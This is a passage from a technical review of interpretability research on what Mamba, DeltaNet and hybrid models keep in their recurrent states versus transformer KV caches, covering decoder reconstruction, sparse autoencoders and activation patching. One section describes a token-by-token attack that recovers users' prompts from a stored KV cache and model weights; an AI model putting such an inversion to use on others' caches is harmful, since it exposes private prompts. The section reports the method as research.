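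The paper's scaling rule implies that these states have roughly 130,000 numbers. The best layers therefore used about 35 numbers for each 15-bit token, or about 0.4 bits per number, although each number occupies 16 or 32 bits. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* derives a law of the same form for Mamba, in which the required state size grows in proportion to the number of stored facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The paper also proves a lower bound that grows at the same rate.

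Lindqvist and Orvieto then compared two complete language models, one with DeltaNet layers and one with softmax attention. Both had been trained only on ordinary text, in windows of 4,096 tokens. When copying passages of 2,048 tokens, the attention model predicted 95.4 per cent of the copy correctly and DeltaNet 56 per cent. After further training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8 per cent on passages of 4,096 tokens. After more training on longer passages, it reached 98 per cent at 16,384 tokens. Its state stayed the same size throughout, so its earlier failure came from what it had learned to store and retrieve.

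This training made DeltaNet worse at predicting passages it had not seen, so the researchers tried a milder method. During the last fifth of ordinary training, they repeated some sentences within each text and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four linear-attention designs, but general language modelling became slightly worse.

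### Decoding the state of a frozen Mamba model

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a separate decoder to find out what a Mamba model with ordinary training keeps in its state, rather than what it can repeat in a copying test. They ran a text through a pretrained model with frozen weights and copied its final recurrent and convolution states into the decoder. The decoder was a second Mamba model that started with the same weights and learned to write out the text from the beginning.

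They did this for models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and texts of 4 to 256 tokens, with a separate decoder for each length. The training text came from the Pile, on which Mamba had been pretrained. They scored reconstructions of 700 new texts by ROUGE F1, which measures overlap with the original and penalises both missing and added words. For the smallest model, the score was 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256.

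The first of these scores is weak evidence about the recurrent state, because a 4-token text fits completely into the convolution state, which in these models holds the last four token representations in each layer. In a 256-token text, the convolution state covers only the last four tokens.

To see what was missing, Hossain and colleagues calculated an omission rate. If "42" occurs twice in the original and once in the reconstruction, its omission rate is 50 per cent. In 256-token blocks of news text, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, and organisations had the highest of any type of named entity.

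| Omission rate | 130M model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Names of organisations | 35.8% | 12.3% |

The smallest model also did worse on mathematical text than on web pages, scoring 41.6 and 69.7 respectively at 256 tokens. Dialect had a smaller effect. On paired tweets, the scores for Standard American English and African American Vernacular English were almost the same at 4 tokens, but at 256 tokens they were 65.3 and 59.7 respectively.

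Rarity in the training data may explain part of this. In a sample of the Pile, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner, such as "the", about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate. Texts that were harder for the model to predict also lost more tokens. These are correlations, and predictable words are also easier for the decoder to guess.

The paper can't settle which part of a text the model loses, because it contradicts itself. According to its discussion, the model forgets tokens at the beginning up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the caption of the chart it cites, later positions have more errors. Either pattern is plausible, since decay weakens early tokens and a left-to-right decoder that skips one word can put every later word in the wrong position. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiments, layers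 with a delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, whereas layers with plain addition did slightly better on the first 16.

### Why a state with room to spare loses text

The appendix of the Mamba study lists 24 layers for the 130-million-parameter model, each with a state of 1,536 by 16 numbers. Together they hold

24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers

A text of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carries 256 × 15.6, or about 4,000 bits, so the state has almost 150 numbers for every bit of text. Layers trained to copy, which used other update rules, achieved 0.4 bits per number. At that rate, the state could hold about 236,000 bits, nearly 60 times what the text requires. This state may hold fewer bits per number, but the margin is so large that lack of capacity can't explain the missing words.

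Mamba may not have learned to store earlier text exactly, because pretraining rewards it for predicting the next token, which seldom requires an exact record. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample of web text, only 1.7 per cent of tokens were the second token of a rare pair that had already occurred in the same context. The model may write a number only weakly to its state if the number rarely helps with prediction, as it did with phone numbers in Yarden and colleagues' experiments.

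Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may also fail to read what the state contains, and one of their tests shows such a failure. When a text consisted of a single repeated token, the smallest model's decoder nearly always produced the right token, but at every length above four it typically kept repeating that token up to the 300-token cut-off. Each decoder had trained on texts of only one length, so during training it didn't need the state to know when to stop.

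The scores for larger models are hard to interpret for the same reason, because a larger model has both a larger state and a larger decoder. The 790-million-parameter model also did better than the 1.4-billion-parameter model at 64 and 256 tokens, despite having a smaller state. A better test would train larger decoders on the 130-million-parameter model's states, or train the same decoder for longer. If the scores rose, the original decoder had failed to recover words that were in the state.

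Numerical precision limits what any decoder can recover from entries that decay quickly. With a constant gate of 0.9, a write falls below the rounding error of newer writes after about 158 tokens in 32-bit numbers and about 53 in BF16. Entries that decay more slowly can still hold the early part of a 256-token text. The raw count of 589,824 numbers therefore overstates the usable capacity by an amount that depends on the learned gates.

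### How much could the decoder have guessed?

Overlap scores such as F1 can be high even when little of the text is recovered intact, because a decoder trained on text learns to write plausible sentences and unrelated English texts share many common words. *ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) reports both F1 and exact matches for a decoder that reconstructs text from a single vector. At 16 tokens, F1 was 0.927, but only 45 per cent of the texts were exactly right. At 32 tokens, F1 was 0.777 and 2 per cent were exactly right. Hossain and colleagues do not report exact matches, but at 256 tokens, where F1 was 0.666, their decoders probably recovered almost no texts exactly.

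Swapping the states would show how much of the score depends on the state. The investigator gives the decoder the state of a different text, of the same length and from the same kind of source, and compares its output with the original text. Any remaining overlap comes from general knowledge of language. Li uses this control for models that answer questions from a sequence of vectors instead of the text. An 8-billion-parameter model identified the topic of a news story 74.3 per cent of the time with the right vectors and 24.5 per cent with another story's vectors, about the same as guessing among four topics. But it guessed the last word of a passage 10.0 per cent of the time with the right vectors and 5.5 per cent with the wrong ones, so it could get more than half of that score without the passage's vectors.

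Hossain and colleagues report no such control, so it's unclear how much of the 66.6 comes from the state. They did test random sequences of number tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help. At 256 tokens, the smallest model scored 0.5 on these sequences, compared with 66.5 on ordinary text. This gap may exaggerate the effect of guessing, because both the model that wrote the state and the decoder were trained on ordinary text. A decoder trained on random tokens would give a fairer comparison.

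Lindqvist and Orvieto ran a similar control in their copying experiments, where models predicted a passage with and without having read it before. Under teacher forcing, DeltaNet got about half of the tokens right in passages it had never seen, so its 56 per cent accuracy at 2,048 tokens was only about 6 points higher than it got without reading the passage first. At 4,096 tokens, the earlier copy made almost no difference. After training on copying, its accuracy was 22.4 per cent without the earlier copy and 99.8 per cent with it, so nearly all of the improvement from training came from memory.

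### Recovering a prompt from a KV cache

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that an investigator with a transformer's cache and weights can recover the prompt one token at a time. Each cache entry belongs to one position and depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. The investigator can therefore run each possible first token through the model and compare the resulting entry with the stored one. Once the first token is known, the same procedure gives the second, and so on.

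For n tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most n × V trials. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is one million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible texts. But an early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the reconstruction, because the investigator then computes every later entry from the wrong preceding text.

The table gives ROUGE-L scores, multiplied by 100, for 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations. ROUGE-L takes word order into account. The fixed rule accepts a candidate token whose entry is unusually close to the stored one, and it sometimes accepts the wrong token. For the calibrated rule, Luo and colleagues first used known prompts to measure how close the right token's entry normally is.

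| Model | Fixed rule: first / middle / last layer | Calibrated rule: first / middle / last layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 50.0 / 56.2 / 43.6 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 70.9 / 61.7 / 68.0 | 99.4 / 99.4 / 99.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.2 / 45.6 / 62.1 | 99.4 / 99.4 / 99.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82.5 / 44.3 / 56.4 | 99.4 / 99.4 / 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 84.2 / 35.5 / 58.0 | 100 / 97.7 / 99.6 |

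The cache of any one of these layers is enough to reconstruct the text, but the attacker's weights have to match those of the attacked model. When Luo and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B using the original model's weights, the calibrated rule scored 86.8 in the first layer but only 12.2 in the middle one. They recovered almost nothing from LLaMA-2-7B using the weights of LLaMA-7B.

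*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical basis for this kind of search. It proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, a transformer never produces the same final vector for two different prompts. So once the preceding tokens are known, the vector at each position identifies its token. The researchers exactly recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from the vectors of a single layer of GPT-2 Small. Ten of the prompts were random token sequences, so the method did not depend on predictable language.

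### Comparing the two records fairly

| | Recurrent state (Hossain and colleagues) | KV cache (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Blocks of 4 to 256 tokens | Chat samples of varying length |
| Model size | 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 1 to 8 billion parameters |
| What the investigator needs | The final states of all layers, the weights and text for training a decoder | The cache of one layer and the weights |
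| Method | A trained decoder writes the text | A search tests each token against its entry |
| Score | ROUGE F1 of 66.6 at 256 tokens (130M model) | ROUGE-L of 97.7 to 100 with matching weights |

The cache gives much better results, but the two studies also differ in method. A decoder produces the text in one attempt, while the search checks every token against the stored cache. The same kind of search could be run with a copy of the recurrent state after every token, because each state depends only on the previous states and the next token. In Qwen3.5-2B, those copies would contain 768 times as many numbers per token as the attention cache. With the final state alone, an investigator can only check complete texts, though a trained decoder could suggest candidates.

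A transformer's final vector is a closer match to a single recurrent state, since it also summarises the whole text in a fixed number of values. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues applies to this vector, but they leave recovering the prompt from it efficiently to future work. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas a vector of 1,024 32-bit numbers has too few possible values to distinguish all texts longer than about 2,100 tokens.

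Li trained decoders on both kinds of summary. The decoder for a transformer's 1,024-number vector recovered only the last 6 to 11 tokens exactly, on average, however long the text. The decoder for a Mamba-2 state compressed to 4,096 numbers did about as well on short texts. Li also trained the summarizing models for reconstruction, so the results don't show what a normally trained model keeps. They do suggest that a transformer has no great advantage when the investigator has only a single summary. Its advantage in the search comes from keeping a separate entry for every token.

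Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying test is the best-matched comparison because both models had the same surrounding architecture, training text and passages. After ordinary training, the attention model copied far more accurately than DeltaNet at 2,048 tokens. After training on copying, the attention model was perfect at 4,096 tokens and DeltaNet was 99.8 per cent accurate. At 8,192 tokens, beyond its training range, the attention model's accuracy fell to 3 per cent, although its cache still had an entry for every token. An investigator can therefore recover text from a cache even when the model can't repeat it.

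### Does the cache come already separated by token?

Some interpretability researchers consider attention easier to study because the cache is already divided by token. The search results partly support this view. Cache entries have a known order and don't decay, and each can be tested separately. The same should hold for the attention layers in a hybrid model, although Luo and colleagues tested only transformers.

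A cache entry contains information about more than its own token, because after the first layer the model computes keys and values from vectors that attention has already mixed with earlier text. Luo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simpler attack on LLaMA-7B that reverses the matrix multiplication that produced the key or value, then looks up the resulting vector in the vocabulary. The attack scored 100 in the first layer, where the vector is just the token's embedding, but 3.6 in the middle layer and 6.2 in the last. In *MEMENTO*, a trained network could recover digits of a passcode from the entries of later, unrelated tokens.

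The search still works in deep layers because it recomputes the mixing from the text recovered so far. It identifies the token at each position but not what else the entry contains. The cache has a separate entry for each position, which makes the text much easier to recover. However, information about a name can also be in later entries, so an investigator who reads or deletes only the name's own entry may miss some of it.

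Mixing between layers also makes it harder to recover text from a recurrent state. For a simplified one-layer Mamba model trained to recall pairs of tokens, *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* multiplies the state by the model's output weights on one side and its query weights on the other. This produces a table with a column for every possible key token and a row for every possible value token, where the largest entries are the stored pairs. The method recovers the pairs, but not their order, from the final state without a trained decoder. It works because each key in this model depends on a single token, which isn't true in deeper layers.

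## Break the state into separate writes with a sparse autoencoder

A singular value decomposition splits one state into components, but it forces them to be at right angles, so they seldom match anything the model wrote. A sparse autoencoder drops this requirement, learning a fixed set of directions from many examples and describing each new example as a sum of a few of them. If these directions matched the writes of recognisable kinds of token, an investigator could list what a state contains without knowing any keys or choosing a fact to look for.

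### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes the superposition hypothesis, described in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than its vectors have coordinates by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns a vector h into a much longer list of activations z, most of them zero:

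z = TopK(W h + b)

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the activations that remain:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vectors d are the entries of a dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², without any labels. For example, a dictionary with the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can describe the vector (1.2, 1.6) as twice the third entry. Without that entry, the description would need both of the others. To learn what an entry represents, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common.

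Separate teams at Conjecture and Anthropic introduced the method for language models in 2023, according to agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*.

### Entries in the form of a write

Most of these autoencoders work on the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so their entries are vectors and can't replace a write to S, which is a matrix. If we flattened a 128-by-128 state into a list of 16,384 numbers and trained an ordinary autoencoder on it, each entry would be an arbitrary matrix that could blend as many as 128 writes.

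WriteSAE, which Young introduced in May 2026, restricts every entry to an outer product u wᵀ, the same form as a write v kᵀ. The vector u is a direction among the values and w a direction among the keys. An entry therefore takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384, and a dictionary of 2,048 entries takes 524,288 instead of 33.6 million. The autoencoder approximates the state as

S ≈ z₁u₁w₁ᵀ + z₂u₂w₂ᵀ + …

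with about 32 of the 2,048 activations in use at a time. Young tried two encoders. One multiplies the flattened state by a full matrix, so it still needs 16,384 weights per entry. The other reads the state with one learned vector and compares the result with another, as a linear probe with outer-product weights does.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers. Young ran 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens through it, saved the states of layers 1, 9 and 17, and trained a separate autoencoder for each head on about five million matrices. With the full encoder, restricting the entries to outer products raised the reconstruction error by 8 per cent in layer 1 and 4 per cent in layer 9, but by 75 per cent in layer 17. The states of layer 17 spread their energy over more directions, with the largest singular value about three times the second, compared with 12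 times in layer 1.

Young trained WriteSAE on S, the accumulated state, although the paper's abstract presents it as an autoencoder for the updates that tokens write. At token 500, S is the sum of what is left of 500 writes, and the active entries have to approximate that sum. The training error doesn't measure whether an entry resembles any single write, so establishing that requires a separate test.

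### Replacing one write

For this test, Young took positions where the autoencoder activated an entry and replaced the outer product that the model had just added to S with the most active entry. The model then continued to its next-token prediction. At the same positions, one control removed the write without replacing it, and a second replaced it with a random outer product.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much each change altered the prediction. If the unmodified model gives token j the probability pⱼ and the altered run gives it p′ⱼ, then

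KL = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / p′ⱼ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the original probabilities of two tokens are 50 per cent each and the altered ones are 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.51 nats.

In head 4 of the three layers, the learned entry gave a lower divergence than deletion at 4,481 of 4,851 positions (92.4%). For that head in layer 9, the median divergence was 0.41 nats with the entry and 1.09 with deletion. In Mamba-2-370M, the medians were 0.97 with the entry, 1.62 with deletion and 2.32 with a random outer product. Results were much worse in other models.

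| Model and location | Positions | Entry closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layers 1, 9 and 17, head 4 | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet 1.3B, layer 12 | 395 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12 | 600 | 48% |
| RWKV-7 1.5B, layer 12 | 6,591 | 45.3% |

In RWKV-7, another recurrent language model, each token's update has rank two. Young concludes that learned entries beat deletion there too, but their win rate of 45.3 per cent is slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

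The autoencoder for the 4-billion-parameter model reconstructed states more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so poor training did not cause its failure. Young argues that reconstructing the state well and matching single writes become separate goals in larger models, and that a future version should train for the match directly. The DeltaNet failure fits this explanation. DeltaNet has no decay gate, and one direction held 97.8 per cent of the state's energy in the tested head. An autoencoder trained on such a state learns what all the writes have in common, which is of little use for replacing a particular one.

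The entry is a rough substitute even where it usually works better than deletion. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, inserting the entry changed the most likely next token about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 70 per cent for deletion.

### Predicting the effect on a later token

Young also derived a formula for how an inserted entry changes the scores of later tokens. Suppose someone adds ε u wᵀ to the state at token s. If the text that follows stays the same, the layer's later keys, values and gates stay the same as well. Subtracting the original state from the altered one therefore cancels all the later writes and leaves only a difference D, which each gated delta-rule update changes to

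Dₜ = αₜ Dₜ₋₁ (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)

The first such update turns wᵀ into wᵀ − β(w·k)kᵀ and multiplies the result by α. If the later keys are nearly at right angles to w, the second term almost vanishes and only the decay remains:

Dₜ ≈ ε (αₛ₊₁ × … × αₜ) u wᵀ

Reading with the query qₜ then changes the head's output by

ε (αₛ₊₁ × … × αₜ)(w·qₜ) u

The model scores each token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final vector by that token's output embedding, e. If the layers above pass the change on without turning it much, the score changes by about

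G × (w·qₜ) × (u·W_Oᵀe)

where W_O is the head's output projection and G combines ε, the decay and the scaling by the rest of the network. The effect is therefore large when the entry has decayed little, the later query matches its key direction, and its value direction points towards the token's embedding. With ε = 1, gates of 0.99 over 20 tokens, a query match of 0.5, an embedding match of 2 and no other scaling, the score rises by 0.82. (The paper's printed formula leaves out W_O, although Young includes it when choosing directions for the generation experiment.)

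The formula doesn't hold if later keys overlap with w, because the delta rule then erases part of the entry, as it does with any stored pair. Gated DeltaNet also normalises each read before passing it on (*Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, 2026), so G has to account for that too.

In head 4 of layer 9, the formula fitted the measured score changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average change. But Young estimated G from the same measurements. One passage of the appendix describes a separate G for every combination of prompt, entry and output token, which would leave the formula very little to predict, while another treats G as the same for all output tokens. The close fit was also limited to the top few tokens, and at rank 50 R² was about 0.05.

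Results were weaker in a separate test, in which Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a particular token's score, then wrote it at one position. The sign of the change in score matched the prediction in 84.6 per cent of 2,000 trials, but the formula predicted the size of the change poorly, with an R² of −0.06.

The formula failed in Qwen3.5-4B (R² = −0.05) and Mamba-2 (R² = −0.07). Young attributes the Mamba-2 result to the lack of the same multiplicative gate. But Mamba-2 has a scalar decay and no erase step, so the derivation up to the read is exact for it, even without the condition on later keys. The problem is more likely in the path from the head to the final scores, or in how the experiment represented the write. The paper calls Mamba-2's write a diagonal matrix, but it is an outer product of Δx and B. Young built the random control for Mamba-2 as an outer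 product, so the error may be only in the description. It still undercuts the paper's argument that entries align less well with Mamba-2's writes because those writes have a different shape.

### What activates an entry

Young describes several entries from head 4 of layer 9. Entry 53 is active on proper nouns and entry 63 on stretches of factual text. Entry 1335, which is active on 5.24 per cent of all tokens, responds to delimiters. For these three, replacement was hardly better than deletion, although a random outer product gave a divergence four to five times as high. An entry can therefore have a recognisable pattern of activity without closely matching what the model writes when the entry is active.

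Young also traced which other heads read these entries. For entry 53, Young names a head in layer 5. Layer 5 comes before layer 9 and can't receive anything from it, so this trace can't support the paper's conclusion.

Entry 412 had a more specific effect. Young first found that deleting the write lowered the probability of the token "space" more than that of any other token. At 150 positions where the entry was active, the deletion lowered the probability of "space" by a median of 11 per cent. But the model would almost never have chosen "space" anyway, since its median rank was about 68,000th before the deletion and 77,000th after. Adding the entry at 150 positions where it was normally inactive had no significant effect.

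### Changing what the model writes

In the generation experiment, Young picked a target token, used the formula to find the value direction that should raise its score, and wrote this direction into the state at three consecutive positions. Each write was three times the size of the model's own write. The model then generated 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely one.

When the target initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, it appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with a third of them without the edit. Targets in the other three groups, which started at about 17,000th or lower, never appeared, although their ranks improved by thousands of places. Over all 1,200 trials, the edit raised the rate from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent. Stronger writes did not help, and at six times the normal size the rate was 16.7 per cent.

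The 100 per cent figure comes from 300 trials that probably involved only two different targets, since the experiment used 30 prompts, five positions and eight target tokens in four groups. The direction came from the model's output weights, not from the learned dictionary. The experiment therefore shows that a small edit to the recurrent state can control an output token, but provides no evidence that WriteSAE's entries are meaningful. On Mamba-2, the same kind of edit produced no increase in 3,600 trials.

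In another experiment, which did use learned entries, Young amplified those most active at sentence boundaries in Qwen3.5-4B. Raising them to five times their normal activation reduced line breaks per 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2, averaged over 40 prompts. At ten times, the count was 13.4, while amplifying a random entry by the same amount gave 19.0. The effect seems real, but it would have been hard to predict from the label, since one might expect stronger boundary entries to produce more line breaks. A similar attempt with proper-noun entries in another layer barely changed the share of capitalised words, which was 8.5 per cent compared with 8.6.

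### Unused and unstable entries

Only 316 of the 2,048 entries in the main dictionary were ever active. A different activation rule left just 16 unused, but about 1,142 were active at once, and the dictionary is meant to describe a state with a few entries.

The entries also depended on the random seed. When Young repeated the training with different seeds, less than 1 per cent of entries had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. A label such as "proper nouns" for entry 53 therefore applies only to one training run. The runs did share a broad division between entries that resembled the model's writes and entries that did not.

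Ordinary sparse autoencoders have this problem too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 per cent of the features in a 131,000-entry dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more favourable result with 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. An entry reappeared, on average, in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though they counted a cosine similarity as low as 0.7 as a match.

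WriteSAE's threshold is stricter than the same threshold would be for single vectors, because the cosine between two outer products is the cosine of their value directions times the cosine of their key directions. If both parts match at 0.7, the outer products match at only 0.49, and a combined score of 0.9 requires about 0.95 for each part. Some of the instability may also be harmless. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable entries together covered nearly the same subspace in every run, so each run had divided the same region differently. The same comparison for WriteSAE would show whether its dictionaries also cover the same part of the state in every run.

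The entries align less closely with the model's writes as the model grows. Among the entries that Young classed as aligned, the median cosine with the write was 0.26 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion. Random outer products of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.008, so the alignment at 27 billion is still above chance, but an entry with a cosine of 0.085 bears very little resemblance to the write.

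### Does beating deletion show that an entry is meaningful?

Deletion is a weak control. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for a network's activations. Removing a write can also put the model in a condition that never occurs in ordinary use. The normalisation in Gated DeltaNet may make this worse. If deletion leaves only a faint read, the layer scales it up to the usual size, along with any crosstalk it contains. An insertion could then do better than deletion just by resembling typical content, even if it doesn't contain what the token wrote.

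Two of Young's results are consistent with this. Entries with a negative cosine to the model's write beat deletion at 91.5 per cent of positions, nearly the same as the 92.7 per cent for entries with a cosine of 0.30 or more. An entry that points away from the real write is unlikely to succeed by reproducing it. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder on flattened states and inserted only the strongest component of its reconstruction. On Gated DeltaNet, this beat deletion 91.36 per cent of the time and WriteSAE did so 91.25 per cent of the time, so the special form of WriteSAE's entries made no difference. The form did help on Mamba-2, where WriteSAE beat deletion 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.3 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder.

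An intervention can also produce the expected effect through the wrong mechanism. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing part of a network's activations altered its behaviour through a normally dormant pathway instead of the one that carried the feature.

Showing that a dictionary entry beats a random outer product adds only a little evidence that the dictionary is useful. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 sparse dictionaries by using their entries to steer a model of astronomical data. All 15 did better than a random direction of the same size, but 13 did worse than the difference between two groups' average activations. Korznikov and colleagues used a harder control for language models. They trained autoencoders whose entries had to stay close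 to their random starting directions, and these scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to facts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

A learned dictionary can also outperform such a control. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), the researchers replaced a learned encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity, and decided in advance what result would count against them. The learned features matched biomedical terms better, scoring 0.10 to 0.13 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right match always comes first.

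A stronger test of WriteSAE would compare each entry with more plausible replacements of the same size, such as the head's average write, a write from another text, and a wrong entry from the same dictionary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the first two as common alternatives to replacing with zero in other interpretability work. If the average write did as well as the chosen entry, the 92.4 per cent would show only that the model needs some ordinary content at that position. A dictionary trained with nearly frozen random entries would test whether learning the directions matters.

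Before running the test, the investigator should also write down what effect they expect an entry to have. For example, an entry for proper nouns should change predictions about names more than predictions about punctuation, and this should hold on new texts and with a dictionary trained from another random seed. Swapping whole states between texts is too coarse to show what a single entry does.

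Deleting one write in one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B changed the prediction by a median of 1.09 nats, a surprisingly large effect, compared with 0.00023 nats in the DeltaNet model. DeltaNet's lack of decay may explain some of this gap, since a new write is then a smaller part of the state, but an error in saving and replaying the state could also contribute. A further check for such an error is to remove the model's own write and put it back, which should give a divergence of zero.

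No published work since May appears to have repeated the replacement test or extended WriteSAE to other models. *DeltaTrace*, from October, is the closest later method. It accounts for the delta rule's erasures, so it doesn't have to assume that later keys miss the entry. It has no dictionary, but its estimates could be used to check Young's formula independently.

### Dictionaries for a key-value cache

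A cache already consists of vectors, so an ordinary dictionary can represent it directly. *Lexico* (2024) learns a dictionary for each layer and rebuilds every cached key and value from a few entries, chosen one at a time to reduce the remaining error as much as possible. Most models rotate keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, so *CSR* (2024) works on the keys before the rotation. A dictionary fitted to sample texts can become outdated during a long chain of reasoning. *FAD-KV* (2026) therefore replaces inactive entries as the model generates, while keeping the dictionary the same size.

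These three methods use dictionaries to save memory, and a small reconstruction error doesn't show that the dictionary entries stand for anything recognisable. But a replacement test would be easier to interpret in a cache than in a recurrent state. Changing one token's value by δ, while leaving its key alone, changes the attention head's output by exactly δ times that token's softmax weight for every later query. Later tokens don't fade or erase the change, so the calculation needs no assumption about their keys.

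## Test whether the model uses what was found

A probe can find a fact in the recurrent state even if the model never uses it. Later queries may not match the key under which a head stored the fact, as in Aquino-Michaels's small models, or the layers above may not use what the head returns. To test whether the stored content affects the output, an investigator has to change the state and see whether the output changes.

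The standard method is activation patching. The investigator runs the model on a clean text that contains the fact and on a corrupted text in which the fact is missing or different, then copies an internal state from the clean run into the corrupted one. The result is usually expressed as the share of the lost behaviour that comes back:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The behaviour is often measured as the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If the right answer leads a wrong one by 4 in the clean run, trails it by 2 in the corrupted run and leads by 2.5 after the patch, the patch has restored 4.5 of the 6 points, or 75 per cent. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such differences over the probability of a single token, and warns that a patch can move several correlated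 variables at once.

### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention on a hybrid model is to keep either its KV cache or its recurrent state and discard the other. Afendulev and colleagues call this split-prefill. They run the model on a context, save both, load only one into an empty memory, and then let the model process a question. The convolution state is loaded only when the recurrent state is. Loading both shows the best score the model could reach, and loading neither would show how much it can answer without the context.

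In a swap, the investigator combines the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that neither record is empty, and checks which context each feature of the answer follows. As a control, both records can come from the same context, which should reproduce the model's normal behaviour. The two contexts should differ only in the properties under test, because swapping a whole state also transfers everything else the state holds. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) gives this warning about swapping whole activation vectors in looped transformers, which pass a text through the same layers several times, and the warning applies equally to recurrent states.

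An investigator can also patch a single layer, head or position. In a KV cache, this can mean replacing the key and value of one token. A recurrent head has no separate entry for each token, so the patch replaces the head's whole matrix at a chosen point in the text, including everything the head has retained up to then. As a fair control, the investigator can patch or remove the same number of randomly chosen heads.

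All these experiments can fail without an error message. Afendulev and colleagues found that much public code for hybrid models uses a restored recurrent state only when the new text arrives one token at a time. If the question arrives as a block, the code starts from a zero state instead, so the restored state appears to contain nothing useful. Same-context controls don't reveal the fault, since the cache alone can produce the right answers. The researchers therefore compared the logits after restoring the state with those after restoring zeros. In one model the largest difference was 0.0000, and it rose to 12.1 when they fed in the question token by token.

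### Facts from the cache, language from the state

Afendulev and colleagues used four small tasks. The model had to look up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, name the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10, answer an English question in one of 18 languages specified in the context, or answer in the style of a persona such as a pirate.

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both / state only / cache only | Falcon-H1-3B: both / state only / cache only |
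|---|---|---|
| Dictionary value | 100% / 0% / 89% | 100% / 0% / 64% |
| List item | 100% / 0% / 98% | 96% / 0% / 83% |
| Prescribed language | 97% / 70% / 1% | 94% / 79% / 1% |
| Persona | 69% / 49% / 14% | 71% / 28% / 6% |

With the recurrent state alone, neither model answered any of the 600 questions on either retrieval task correctly. A list of four short words is far too short to fill the state, so lack of room can't explain the failures. With the cache alone, the models kept most of their retrieval accuracy but almost never answered in the prescribed language.

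In the swap experiment, each of two contexts had its own dictionary and language instruction. When the researchers combined the cache from one context with the state from the other, the answer gave the value from the first context in the language of the second, as predicted. Both held in every trial with Qwen3.5-4B and in at least 99 per cent of trials with Falcon-H1-3B.

The instruction remains in the cache. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it should use, it gave the language's correct English name in 90 per cent of cases with only the cache, but hardly ever wrote in that language. With only the state, it gave the language's name in the language itself 95 per cent of the time, which may just mean that it was already writing in that language. The pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-4B, which gave the right name half the time with only the cache, and was not clear in Falcon-H1-3B.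 A model can therefore leave content in a cache unused too, even though *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear decoder typically identifies 50 to 80 per cent of a prompt's tokens from one layer's cached vectors.

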